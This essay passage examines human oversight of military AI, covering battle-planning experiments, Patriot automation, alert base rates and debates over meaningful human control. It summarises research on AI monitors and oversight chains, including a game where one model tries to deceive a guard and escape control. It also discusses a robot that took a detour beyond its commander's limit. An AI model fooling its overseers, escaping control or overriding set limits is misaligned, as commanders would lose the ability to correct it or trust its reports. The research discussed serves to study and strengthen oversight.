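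*Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that 97% of the best tool's plans in the third experiment were viable and tactically valid. It quotes Ohlund as saying that his team saw no hallucinations, meaning incorrect or irrelevant output. But the simulation could not fully model weather, so staff had to announce effects such as a closed airfield themselves. The 97% is therefore weak evidence that the software had stopped making mistakes like the one with the infrared weapon.

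The test conditions may also have lowered the human score of 48%. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that the organisers deliberately gave people problems outside their normal training. One junior participant had no experience with electronic warfare. Everyone had about 20 pages of documents to read beforehand, and people forgot or misremembered parts of them under pressure. The company behind the best tool, by contrast, had reworked every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. The comparison is between the best of several tools and typical people. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

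The result still matters, because tired staff also face unfamiliar problems in war. Software with well-prepared data may well produce better plans than they do, but that doesn't mean they can supervise it. At a 97% success rate, three plans in every 100 are bad, and the Air Force's releases don't report how many bad plans the operators caught.

Faster planning does not automatically leave more time for review. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management experiment* reports that the Air Force linked three kinds of tool into one workflow in May 2026. Captain Adam Sochia said that one tasking had previously taken his team 50 minutes to an hour, and that with the software they finished five or six in that time, or roughly one every 10 minutes. The team used the time it saved to do more taskings. Elizabeth Frost, who led a later DASH experiment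 for the Air Force Research Laboratory, said that a well-designed team of people and machines can free up an operator's mental resources, according to ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*. New tasks are likely to take up that freed attention unless a commander reserves some of it for checking.

### When the ranking becomes the decision

Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy* that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in one hour during the second experiment. An officer trying to read 6,000 options from one tool in an hour would have 0.6 seconds for each. At one minute per option, the review would take 100 hours, so a headquarters would need 100 reviewers to keep up with a single tool.

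People therefore review a shortlist. DefenseScoop reports that the DASH tools ranked options by the commander's intent and the developing situation, and often gave reasons for the ranking. At 20 problems an hour, an officer has three minutes per problem, or 36 seconds for each of the top five options. That may be enough for a useful comparison, but each problem had about 300 options, and the ranking excludes about 295 of them before the officer sees any.

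Small changes in the ranking rule can change which plans the officer sees. Suppose the software gives each plan up to 10 points for speed and up to 10 for keeping civilians safe. Plan A scores 9 and 5, and plan B scores 6 and 9. If speed counts for 70% of the total, A wins by 7.8 to 6.9. If the two count equally, B wins by 7.5 to 7.0. With only two plans, the officer would see both and could overrule the ranking, but if there were 300, a plan like B could fall to fortieth place and never be shown to the officer.

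The commander should therefore choose the weights used to score plans, or at least know them. Some considerations should be fixed limits instead. If danger to civilians only lowers a plan's score, enough speed can make up for it. A limit that removes every plan above a certain risk prevents this.

A shortlist can also contain bad plans. If 97% of options are valid and the errors are spread evenly through the list, about one in seven five-plan shortlists will contain an invalid plan. If 70% are valid, about five in six will. A good ranking would push the invalid plans down, but one that ignores cloud would not lower a plan for using an infrared weapon in cloudy conditions.

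The list may then go up the chain of command. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that an air battle manager has no authority to order a space or cyber action and has to package the options for a general. He wants computers to help present the "highest quality menu of decisions". The general would then choose from a list that the software had narrowed and a battle manager had perhaps narrowed again.

Headquarters can check a ranking without reading every option. The display could include the best plan under a different set of weights, or a plan that uses a different kind of force. Staff could also sample the rejected options after the operation. If 5% of the rejected options should have been on the shortlist, a random sample of 60 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. This check would come too late to change the first decision, but it could improve the ranking before the next one.

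### Reported review times in Gaza

The best-known claim about hurried review concerns Israel's bombing of Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, and its Hebrew partner Local Call. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers described a system called Lavender that had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target early in the war. According to the investigation, this check was mainly meant to confirm that the target was a man, although the army knew from a sample that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

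The Israeli military denied this account in a statement published by The Guardian. It said it does not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could attack. Under its procedure, analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the military's own directives.

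The two accounts conflict over both the system's purpose and how people used it. Analysts may not have followed the written procedure on a busy shift, and the testimony of six officers can't establish how common a 20-second check was. The 20-second figure is one officer's estimate of his own work, and nobody outside the military has published records that would confirm or refute it.

If the officers' description is accurate, the content of the check was a bigger problem than its length. With an error rate of 10%, 100 of every 1,000 people marked would be marked by mistake. Confirming that each person was a man would remove only the women among those 100, even if the check took two minutes.

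### Ukraine and the 2026 Iran war

Ukraine uses software to find targets on a similarly large scale. Its Avengers platform can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week in video from drones and cameras, according to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief. People still validate the targets and decide which ones deserve scarce munitions, and Ukrainian officials say the system filters information for human judgment instead of replacing it. The article warns that exhausted analysts may approve recommendations they can't properly reconsider.

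The volume alone doesn't show that this has happened. One analyst on duty around the clock would have 50 seconds for each of 12,000 detections, but ten on duty at all times would have more than eight minutes per detection, and many detections may never become proposals to attack. Whether the review is meaningful depends on staffing, how many detections lead to strikes, and what the analysts can see.

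Ukraine no longer requires a person to approve each interception by another system, the Octopus drone, which can find and destroy incoming Russian drones on its own. The article argues that requiring approval during a mass attack could lead to more deaths than letting the interceptors act under rules set beforehand. This is plausible, since the targets are unmanned and a delay lets them through, but the article does not compare casualties under the two arrangements.

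According to the article, the same pressure exists in the 2026 war between Iran and the United States and Israel, where both sides have used thousands of cheap, partly autonomous attack drones. Those numbers show how many threats defenders may face at once, but not how long anyone reviewed a target, so they don't prove claims that people rubber-stamped AI recommendations in that war.

### Pre-authorisation

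When there is too little time to approve each action, people can approve a class of machine actions in advance, within stated limits of target, place and time. This is called pre-authorisation. Whether it satisfies law and policy is a separate question from whether it gives a commander practical control.

In the Patriot missile system, for example, software decides which tracks are hostile and threatening and in what order to engage them, according to the U.S. Army's *Field Manual No. 44-85*. Switching to automatic mode therefore approves a series of future launches, subject only to the operator's veto.

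A commander might, for example, allow a battery to fire automatically from 2 to 4 a.m. at ballistic missiles that would land within five miles of an airfield. The permission could exclude all aircraft and allow no more than eight interceptors. Each limit deals with a different risk:

- The target limit protects aircraft, as long as the software labels them correctly.
- The place limit stops the battery from spending missiles on threats to empty desert.
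- The time limit makes someone reconsider the permission before it continues.
- The limit on interceptors caps the damage if the software starts reacting to false tracks.

The main advantage of pre-authorisation is that the commander can spend an hour on these limits, with advice from air controllers and lawyers, whereas the crew may have seconds for each launch. Its main weakness is that the commander approves a description of targets, and the software classifies which tracks fit it. A limit of "ballistic missiles only" would not have excluded the false missile track that led to the loss of the American F/A-18 in 2003.

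The Patriot shootdown of a British Tornado exposed a similar weakness in limits set beforehand, even though the Patriot crew made the decision to fire. Caplin (2004), then a British defence minister, told Parliament that Patriot's rules of engagement had not been robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft. A crew could therefore follow the rules and still shoot one down.

Permissions also rest on assumptions about the kind of war they are for, and they can spread to settings with different risks. Hawley learned from one of the contractor's engineers that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. In a nuclear war, a commander might accept a high risk of hitting the wrong object. Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft fly and tracks are harder to classify. When the army first fielded it in 1984,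 crews were instructed not to use the automatic mode. Crews needed that mode against Iraqi ballistic missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, and the army came to rely on it afterward.

### Who can stop it, and what happens when the links fail

Several people may be able to stop an automatic engagement. The operator can override it before launch or abort the missile in flight, both from the crew's station. A higher headquarters can order the battery to hold fire, but the order is useful only if it arrives in time. Commanders can also prevent any launch by keeping the launchers on standby.

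Operators who can cancel a launch may still have little control over the process that leads to it. Hawley describes Patriot's automatic mode as mostly all-or-none, with few points where operators can influence the engagement logic. A more flexible system might let a crew suspend automatic fire in one sector, or against one doubtful track, while keeping it elsewhere. Everyone with the power to stop or release the weapons would also need to see which permissions were active. A display of these permissions might have warned the battalion officer whose order led to the loss of the F/A-18.

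If communications fail, headquarters can no longer narrow or cancel a permission, so the commander has to decide beforehand what the machine will do. The permission can end when the link goes down, which protects friendly forces from outdated orders but lets an enemy switch off the defence by jamming the radio. Or the machine can continue within its stored limits, which keeps the defence working but without updates from headquarters. An aircraft flying at 500 miles an hour covers 83 miles in 10 minutes, so friendly aircraft could soon be on a route that headquarters opened after the link failed and that the battery has no record of.

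One compromise is to fall back to firing only in self-defence. The isolated battery that shot down the Tornado had this authority, which was formally narrow, but the crew had to use it when they had the least information. The British inquiry thought a better view of the wider airspace would probably have helped them recognise the Tornado as friendly, according to a copy of its findings in *Gulf Tornado BOI Published (Merged)*, a thread on an aviation forum.

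A short expiry time limits how outdated a permission can become. If headquarters must renew permissions every 10 minutes, no battery can act on one more than 10 minutes old. But the renewals add work for headquarters, and each missed message could end the defence. The period could reasonably be longer for a battery that can fire only at incoming missiles than for a drone looking for targets on the ground.

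### Slowing the machine

A force can also keep human review by slowing the software down. The force might cap the number of proposals or require a minimum pause before anyone can approve one. If the DASH tools had offered only three options for each of their 20 problems, an officer would have had a minute for each option, but might never have seen a better fourth one.

For planned operations, the delay from human review can be small. If software writes a plan in one minute and a compulsory review takes 10 more, the plan is still ready eight minutes sooner than one that staff take 19 minutes to write by hand. But a longer pause gives a mobile target more time to leave, and an enemy who doesn't pause may act first.

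Even a short pause may be too long when defending against missiles. A compulsory 30-second wait is at least twice as long as the destroyer captain has to decide, so his ship would be defenceless even against a missile that its crew had detected in time. Whether waiting helps also depends on what the object turns out to be. A delay would probably have saved the Tornado, but if the object had been a real anti-radiation missile, the same delay could have let it kill the battery's crew and destroy its radar.

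### Reserving the gravest actions

The other option is to let machines handle routine actions and require a person's approval for the most serious ones. Commanders could, for instance, require approval for any attack on a crewed aircraft or any strike near a hospital. This focuses limited human attention where a mistake would do the most harm. The military drawback is delay in those cases, which grows if many of them reach the same senior officer at once.

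According to Hawley, after the second Patriot shootdown in 2003, the US Air Force, which had operational control over the batteries, took away their authority to fire even in self-defence. They could then engage only with specific approval from the Air Force's controlling authority. Hawley writes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for such approval and that the decision in effect took Patriot "out of the fight". Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop, so the rule's effect on missile defence was never tested. Hawley reports that similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

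The Cipher Brief recommends dividing decisions between people and machines by urgency as well as by stakes. People would approve high-stakes decisions that can wait, while supervised machines would handle large numbers of urgent defensive ones. This works for a planned strike on a building and for a wave of drones. It is unclear who should decide when a decision is both urgent and high-stakes, as it was for the crew that saw the Tornado descending toward them.

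Commanders can make such cases rarer by keeping friendly aircraft out of the airspace where a battery may fire automatically. But aircraft then have to take longer routes and burn more fuel, and troops under the closed airspace may lose air support. A pilot who strays into it with a broken transponder would still depend on the battery's crew noticing the mistake within seconds.

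## Can machines share the work of supervising other machines?

People who have too many machines to watch, or too little time to decide, can have another machine do some of the watching. A monitor can check each action against fixed limits, an alerting system can flag suspicious cases for a person to review, and an AI model can judge the work of other AI models. Each reduces how much a person has to look at but adds another machine that someone has to supervise.

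### Monitors that enforce fixed limits

The F-16 fighter's automatic ground collision avoidance system continuously predicts the aircraft's path. If that path runs into the ground and the pilot doesn't react, the system takes over, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the general design, known as Simplex. Normally, a complex controller that nobody has fully verified runs the machine. A monitor checks whether the machine is about to breach a preset limit, for example by hitting terrain or accelerating hard enough to damage its structure. If it is, a switch transfers control to a simple backup controller that engineers have verified.

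The monitor responds the same way whether a software bug, a mistaken order or an enemy intrusion is about to make the machine break a limit. Some designs don't need a correct backup. In examples from *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021), the main controller sends groups of up to 15 aircraft across a circle on paths that would make them collide in the middle. The backup can make mistakes too, but a check made while the system runs keeps the aircraft apart.

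A monitor of this kind, like the software that checks an AI agent's orders against written limits, misses any harm its limits don't describe. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that most such filters protect only the vehicle, not the mission. It proposes also checking whether a command leaves the vehicle able to reach its checkpoints, stay out of restricted areas and keep within its remaining budget. A headquarters could use similar checks to reject a plan that leaves a drone without enough fuel to return, but these checks would not detect that the target was a school.

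Command systems also often lack a safe backup action. An aircraft about to hit the ground can nearly always climb, but a missile battery that holds fire to avoid hitting a friendly aircraft leaves the airfield exposed if the target is actually a missile. Planning software is easier to protect, because the monitor can block a doubtful order and refer it to an officer.

People supervise this kind of monitor mostly in advance. Engineers verify the monitor and its backup, and commanders choose the limits. After each intervention, someone should check whether the machine was misbehaving or the limit was wrong.

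### One real alert in 106

An alerting system can look for harmful actions that break no stated limit. It scores each action and sends those above a threshold to a person. For example, it might flag a permitted supply order that is unusual for the unit that sent it. But harmful actions are rare, so even an accurate system produces mostly false alerts.

Suppose the AI agents in a headquarters take 10,000 actions a day, one of which is harmful. A monitoring system catches 95% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. On average, it raises 0.95 real alerts a day and about 100 false ones, so only about 1 alert in 106 is real.

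The system still saves a great deal of work, since an officer has 101 actions to check instead of 10,000. At five minutes each, that takes a little over eight hours. The problem is that the officer learns to expect false alarms. Someone who dismissed every alert unread would be right 105 times out of 106, and about four in ten officers would get through their first 100 alerts without seeing a real one. If the officer starts skipping half the alerts, the share of harmful actions caught falls from 95% to about 48%, even though the software works as well as before. Complacency, by contrast, develops when a machine is almost never wrong.

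Raising the threshold reduces false alerts but lets more harmful actions through. The table shows this trade-off under the common simplification that the scores of harmless and harmful actions follow bell curves of equal width.

| Harmful actions caught | Harmless actions flagged | Alerts per day | Real alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 5% | 501 | 1 in 506 |
| 95% | 1% | 101 | 1 in 106 |
| 81% | 0.1% | 11 | 1 in 13 |
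| 60% | 0.01% | 1.6 | 1 in 2.7 |

The best threshold depends on what share of the alerts the officer checks properly. If the officer can properly check only 60% of 101 alerts a day, the officer and the system together catch 57% of harmful actions. With 11 alerts a day, the officer might check them all properly, and together they would catch 81%. A system that misses more harmful actions can therefore protect the force better, as long as the officer checks the shorter list properly.

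A headquarters can also raise the share of alerts that are real by monitoring fewer actions. If the harmful action is always among the 500 that involve a strike, the original system could monitor only those, and about 1 alert in 6 would be real. This works only if the headquarters knows which kinds of action could be harmful.

The officer who reads the alerts can't tell how many harmful actions the system misses. Only about 1 in 198,000 of the actions it leaves unflagged is harmful, so someone who read 100 unflagged actions a day would need more than five years, on average, to find one. To estimate the miss rate, the headquarters would have to plant harmful actions and count how many the system flags.

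### How good an aid has to be

In a 2007 synthesis, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon estimated how reliable an aid must be to be better than none. They collected 35 comparisons from 16 studies in which people worked with and without an imperfect aid. They scored each comparison by whether the aid had significantly helped or hurt, and plotted the scores against how often the aid was right. The trend line crossed from harm to help when the aid was right 70% of the time, with a margin of uncertainty from 63% to 77%.

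Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) repeated the analysis in *Separation Management*, a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, using a stricter method and a partly different set of studies. They measured the size of each effect, not only whether it was significant, and put the crossing point at 65%, with a much wider margin of 39% to 72%. Only 2 of their 12 studies found that an aid did harm, and both came from the same research group and used similar tasks. Without those two, there would have been no crossing point. The 70% figure is therefore a rule of thumb, and it applies only to people who know that the aid makes mistakes and can see the raw data, which a commander reading a summary often can't.

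Percentage correct is also a poor measure for rare events. The alerting system in the example is right 99% of the time, but one that never raised an alert would be right 99.99% of the time. Rein and colleagues found this problem with Conflict Probe, software that warns air traffic controllers up to 20 minutes before two aircraft may come too close. It passed the 65% mark when they counted every case in which it correctly gave no alert, and fell below it when they counted none of those cases. Controllers generally thought it raised too many false alarms.

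Two automated aids that are right equally often can affect people differently. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested students in a flight simulation with two aids that were each right 60% of the time. One caught every event but raised many false alarms, and the other raised no false alarms but missed 80% of events. The false alarms reduced performance by more than two standard deviations, while the misses had no statistically clear effect. But in an earlier drone experiment by Dixon and Wickens, both kinds of aid did some harm. In another study, certified air traffic controllers performed better with an aid that caught everything, although a quarter of its alerts were false. False alarms are therefore not always worse than misses, and a professional who can check alerts quickly may tolerate many false ones.

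People also get less out of good aids than they could. Bartlett and McCarley, in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, gave people aids that were right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. The two better aids improved performance and the 60% one did not, but people still fell well short of the best use of the aid's advice. McCarley (2020) found that people working with a fairly sensitive aid combined their judgments with the aid's much less efficiently than pairs of people combined theirs. Adding an accurate monitor to a crew will therefore usually improve results by less than its accuracy suggests.

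How an aid presents its results also matters. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, describe an experiment by Rovira and colleagues in which people matched friendly units to enemy targets. Some saw a list of possible matches with distances and other facts, and others saw a ranking, a shortlist or a single recommendation. When the software was wrong, accuracy fell sharply for people given any kind of recommendation, but not for those given the plain list. The effect was stronger when the software was right 80% of the time than when it was right 60%. An alert that shows what triggered it without giving a verdict may therefore be safer, though slower to read.

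### Automation that responds to the operator

Adaptive automation monitors the operator as well as the machines. It takes over some tasks when the operator is overloaded and can give them back when the workload drops. The trigger can be an event such as an incoming missile, a drop in the operator's performance, a physical sign such as heart rate, a prediction of when the work will be hardest, or a combination of these.

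In a study by Hilburn and colleagues, software advised military air traffic controllers on how to guide aircraft down. The controllers' workload was lower when the software came on only in heavy traffic than when it ran all the time.

Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser tested the idea with 16 young adults in simulated five-minute reconnaissance missions (*Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, 2009). Each person identified targets seen by a drone, helped a ground robot around obstacles, answered radio messages and watched a map for units that moved. In some missions, they did everything themselves. In others, software took over target identification halfway through. In a third type, called adaptive, the software took over at the same point only if the person had noticed fewer than half of the changes on the map.

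| After the halfway point | No automation | Fixed automation | Adaptive automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map changes noticed | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Questions about the situation answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload, rated out of 100 for the whole mission | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

The experiment shows clearly that people did better on their other tasks when software took over one of them. It is much weaker evidence that adapting the software to the person helps. People did so badly on the map that the software switched on in 60 of the 64 adaptive missions, at the same moment as in the fixed ones. The two conditions were almost identical, so it is hard to see how the trigger could have caused the difference between them. The difference in answers to questions about the situation was also not statistically significant.

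Critics such as Charles Billings and David Woods, who raised the objection in 1994, warn that an adaptive system can confuse operators because they may not be able to predict its behaviour. The officer whose order led to the loss of the F/A-18 in 2003 had already lost track of the Patriot batteries' mode, and software that could also change the mode would have given him more to follow. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo reply that several simulator studies found no such loss of awareness, but they accept that this may not hold in practice. The 2009 experiment could not resolve the disagreement, because each mission had at most one switch, and both a voice and a text message announced it.

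The operator can instead decide when to switch. This makes the system more predictable, but it gives the operator another decision to make when they are busiest. A compromise is to set the conditions for switching before the mission, as the US Army did with an experimental assistant for helicopter pilots. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo suggest that the software should at first either ask permission to take over or announce that it will do so unless the operator objects. They would allow it to act without permission only to protect the crew.

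Measuring a decline in someone's performance is also too slow for a crew with 15 seconds to veto a launch, because it takes from tens of seconds to many minutes. Heart rate and brain activity respond faster, but Chen and colleagues note that, of the studies they compared, none of the three that used brain and body signals showed an advantage over automation that was always on. For missile defence, a trigger based on events, such as the number of incoming tracks, is probably more practical.

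### AI models as judges

An AI model can examine plans and explanations that no fixed rule covers. It could notice that a plan to hold a bridge for fleeing civilians is still in effect after they have left. To do this, it needs to see the reasoning as well as the result. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) points out that a monitor which checks only conclusions will pass every right answer reached by faulty reasoning. For example, a planning agent may recommend the right route because of a mistake that will later make it recommend the wrong one.

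*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested how well AI models supervise other agents in a simulated online shop. The agents handled refunds, product recalls and damaged stock. Before each irreversible action, a supervising model saw the work so far and could let the action proceed or replace it. It could intervene only once per run, and it didn't know whether the agent would fail. After an intervention, the researchers restored the shop to its earlier state and let the agent continue from the new action five times. They compared its success rate with that of five runs continued from the original action, so that the supervisor got no credit for problems the agent would have solved anyway.

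Researchers also asked models to explain failed runs afterwards. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at finding the decisive mistake but the weakest of the five live supervisors. On the same runs, it scored 14.5 points lower at preventing failures than at explaining them. The two best live supervisors scored too closely to rank, and one was a small model with publicly available weights. A headquarters therefore shouldn't choose a live monitor based on how well it reviews finished operations.

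The test was also easier than real supervision. Of the 87 runs, 62 were heading for failure, so a supervisor that suspected every agent would have been right 71% of the time. In a headquarters where 1 action in 10,000 is harmful, suspecting every action would produce 9,999 false alarms for each harmful action caught. The agents were also making honest mistakes in office work, with nobody trying to deceive them.

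When one AI system judges another, someone still has to check the judge, and a person may not be able to follow its reasoning either. One proposal is debate, in which two models argue opposite sides and a person decides between them. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that people and AI models judge less accurately when they hear from a single adviser who has to defend the wrong answer half the time. Human judges often erred because the lone adviser had obscured the relevant evidence. A planning tool that argues for one course of action is also a lone adviser, though it may be wrong less often than the adviser in the study. The review *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) considers the evidence for debate mainly theoretical and finds it too early to rank such methods for agents doing real work.

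### Chains of AI overseers

A stronger model may be able to fool a weaker one that checks it. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often this would happen and whether a chain of overseers would help. In the chain, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one. If the stronger model passes, people trust it to check the next.

Engels and colleagues treat each check as a game between a Guard, which tries to keep control, and a Houdini, which tries to escape it. They rate the players on the Elo scale used in chess:

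Chance that the Guard wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(gap ÷ 400))

The gap is the Houdini's rating minus the Guard's. The Guard wins half the time when the ratings are equal and 1 game in 11 when the Houdini is 400 points ahead. Each model also has a separate rating for general ability. In the theory, general ability doesn't affect a model's game rating until the model is capable enough to play the game. Above that point, the game rating rises steadily with general ability until it levels off.

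Suppose a Guard must oversee a Houdini with 800 more points of general ability, and each point of ability adds one point to the game rating. At equal ability, the Guard would be 400 points ahead. Checking this Houdini directly therefore leaves the Guard 400 points behind, with a 9% chance of success. If the gap is split into two steps of 400 points, each check is an even contest, and the chance that both succeed is 50% × 50% = 25%. With four steps of 200 points, each check succeeds 76% of the time and the whole chain succeeds 33% of the time. A fifth step slightly lowers the overall chance because it adds another check that can fail.

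Adding overseers helps only where checking is easier than cheating. If the game gives Guards no such advantage, one direct check would succeed about 1% of the time, and two steps would succeed slightly less often.

Engels and colleagues measured the ratings in four games and calculated how well the best chain would do against a Houdini with 400 points more general ability. The chain would succeed 13.5% of the time in Mafia, a party game about finding a hidden killer, and 10.0% when Guards looked for sabotage in computer code. In debate, it would succeed 51.7% of the time, but a judge who flipped a coin would get 50%. It would succeed least often, 9.4% of the time, in a game they called Wargames.

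The wargame is set at a fictional AI company, not in an army. One model, Houdini, tries to gain people's trust and escape, while another, Guard, tries to stop it. Over five simulated months, each player sends five actions a month to a third model, the narrator, which writes a story of that month's events. At the end, the narrator decides whether Houdini escaped. Using a more capable model improved results for Guard but not for Houdini.

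This is weak evidence about command posts. The narrator decided what worked by what made a plausible story, and the same invented scientist, Dr. Anya Sharma, appeared in 12% of the games. The Houdini had been told to play a role, and Engels and colleagues acknowledge that describing an escape is very different from carrying one out. The figures could be too pessimistic, because a command system may be more likely to make an honest mistake than to deliberately work against its supervisor, and a real supervisor may be able to check the system's reports against a sensor or cut its access to weapons. They could also be too optimistic, because Engels and colleagues didn't play out a whole chain. They multiplied the results of single checks, which assumes that one failure doesn't make the next more likely.

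*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) offers more encouraging evidence about weak overseers. It found that a weaker model's criticism could improve a stronger model in training, even when the critic gave only a general direction for revision. The result suggests that criticising work is easier than judging whether it is right. But it may not carry over to live oversight, because a model in training can learn from thousands of imperfect comments, while a live overseer may have to stop a particular strike.

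In their theory, Engels and colleagues put a more capable model at each step of the chain, but an army might put the same model at the crew's station, in the battalion and in the division. The higher copies would have more authority than the lower ones without being any better at finding mistakes.

### When the monitor and the machine fail together

A second monitor is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose another alerting system with the same error rates rechecks the 101 daily alerts. If its errors were independent of the first system's, only about one of the 100 false alerts would remain, and nearly half of the remaining alerts would be real. A copy of the first system reading the same data would repeat all 100 false alerts.

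Different models make some of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. They agreed more often when they came from the same developer, used the same underlying design, or were both more accurate. An army that buys the two best models so that one can check the other may therefore catch fewer errors than it expects.

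Shared data can cause the same problem. If a target-recognition system labels a bus as a supply truck, a planning agent may propose a strike on it. An AI judge that reads the same label will approve the plan, and so will a fixed-limit monitor whose rule allows strikes on supply trucks. The commander then sees a proposal that has passed two checks, although neither verified what the vehicle was. Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, recommends counting the separate sources of evidence for an approval rather than the monitors that gave it.

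The shared data layers that now connect every echelon make it harder to keep separate sources of information, so a headquarters has to preserve those sources deliberately. For air defence, one such source could be a schedule of friendly flights, because a broken transponder doesn't change it. The schedule would have to reach the battery even when its main radio is down, and it would list the wrong time for a pilot who returns early.

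## Where in the chain of command must human judgment be exercised?

The last human decision before an attack may be made by an operator who can see the target, or by a commander who released the weapon an hour earlier from a distant headquarters. Governments, soldiers and campaigners disagree about whether the commander's decision is enough. Many advocates of meaningful human control, including the campaign group Human Rights Watch, want a person to judge each attack, with the time and information to refuse it. Others accept judgment made earlier and at a higher level of command, when a commander authorises a weapon, sets its limits and takes responsibility for the result.

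### The case for judging each attack

Meaningful human control has no agreed definition. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing the concept but takes four common elements from earlier studies of it. First, operators need training and clear information. Second, they need a way to intervene and enough time to understand the situation before they do. Third, the weapon must behave predictably in thorough tests. Fourth, someone must be accountable for the weapon at every stage from design to retirement. A Patriot crew with 15 seconds to veto a launch would struggle to understand the situation in time.

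The best argument for this view is that whether an attack is lawful can depend on facts that change at the last moment. The Geneva Conventions protect soldiers who are wounded or surrendering, and the Red Cross worries that autonomous weapons cannot tell them from fighters, according to the newsletter Banner and Backbone's *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028* (2026). *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) gives the example of a child crouching by a road, who could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. Ramos argues that soldiers work out which by reading behaviour and context, whereas software only compares sensor data with patterns it has learned.

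Ramos bases his case on his own mistake. In 2009 he was leading US Army Rangers in Afghanistan, 20 hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, but they fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. His experience shows that a person on the spot can be wrong even when several sources agree. Ramos accepts that software which flagged contradictions between sensors might have helped him, but he wants a human to make the decision, informed by the software.

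Some opponents would object even to a machine that never misidentified a target. Georgia Hinds, a Red Cross legal adviser, told Al Jazeera of "a fundamental ethical concern" with letting an algorithm determine life-and-death decisions.

Missile defence is the hardest case for requiring a person to judge each attack. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, has an automatic mode for when more threats approach a ship than a person can track. Waiting for a separate judgment on each missile could sink the ship. The Red Cross calls for a ban on using autonomous weapons against people and would restrict their other uses to military objectives, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). This position avoids much of the problem because an incoming missile with nobody aboard would still be a permitted target.

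### The case for judging earlier

Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argues that an informed human decision before the use of force is enough. With the Phalanx gun, a commander authorises its use to protect the ship and an operator switches it to automatic, so both exercise judgment although neither assesses individual incoming missiles. He then imagines an air-to-air missile that picks its own target after launch, in a battle where enemy jamming has cut communications and a weapon that needed last-moment approval would be useless. Nobody could overrule the missile, but a commander would have authorised the use of force and an operator would have fired it.

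He also points out that armed forces already use missiles that nobody can supervise all the way to the target. He thinks the term "loop" suggests continuous oversight that even conventional weapons lack. He makes an exception for nuclear weapons, for which the 2022 US policy explicitly keeps a human in the loop.

Horowitz is defending a policy that his own Pentagon office rewrote, and his missile example understates the change by describing the new missile as today's with a smarter seeker. The crew of a present-day homing missile is supposed to select a target first and fire so that the seeker is likely to find only that target. If the new missile searches for any aircraft of a certain kind, the software selects the target, which the crew used to do.

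Meaningful human command is a more recent version of the argument. Kate Devitt introduced the term in 2023 and compared the idea to the instructions patients leave about their future medical care. A commander would likewise state in advance which actions a machine may take in a range of situations. Hepworth and colleagues base their version on mission command, the practice of giving subordinates an aim and letting them choose the method. The machine acts on its own within the commander's intent, and the unit as a whole is accountable through its training, rules and shared controls.

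In one fictional example, an unarmed robot vehicle takes a wounded soldier to hospital during a battle. The commander chooses one of three routes and asks the robot for a report and a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the only acceptable detour adds 7%. The robot's message fails to get through, so the robot takes the detour without approval. The commander approves it when the message finally arrives.

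Hepworth and colleagues treat this as mission command working as it would between people, which is probably right for an ambulance. On a 40-minute journey, the detour would exceed the limit by only 48 seconds, and stopping could kill the patient. But if an armed machine applied the same reasoning to limits on where it may fire, it would stay within the commander's limits only when its own calculations supported them. A commander who relies more on limits set in advance must therefore give the machine less freedom to override them.

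### What can a commander foresee?

The main question in the dispute is whether a commander authorising an attack can foresee the circumstances that matter. This depends partly on how old the commander's information will be when the weapon strikes. Mother Jones reports that many drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine have software that takes over for the last 500 metres. At 60 miles an hour, a drone covers that distance in about 19 seconds, so little is likely to change after the operator hands over control.

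Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a much harder case. A brigade sends a drone swarm to attack a particular formation of enemy tanks that reconnaissance found 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. The commander approved an attack on a formation that no longer exists, and it is unclear whether the swarm may search for the tanks one by one.

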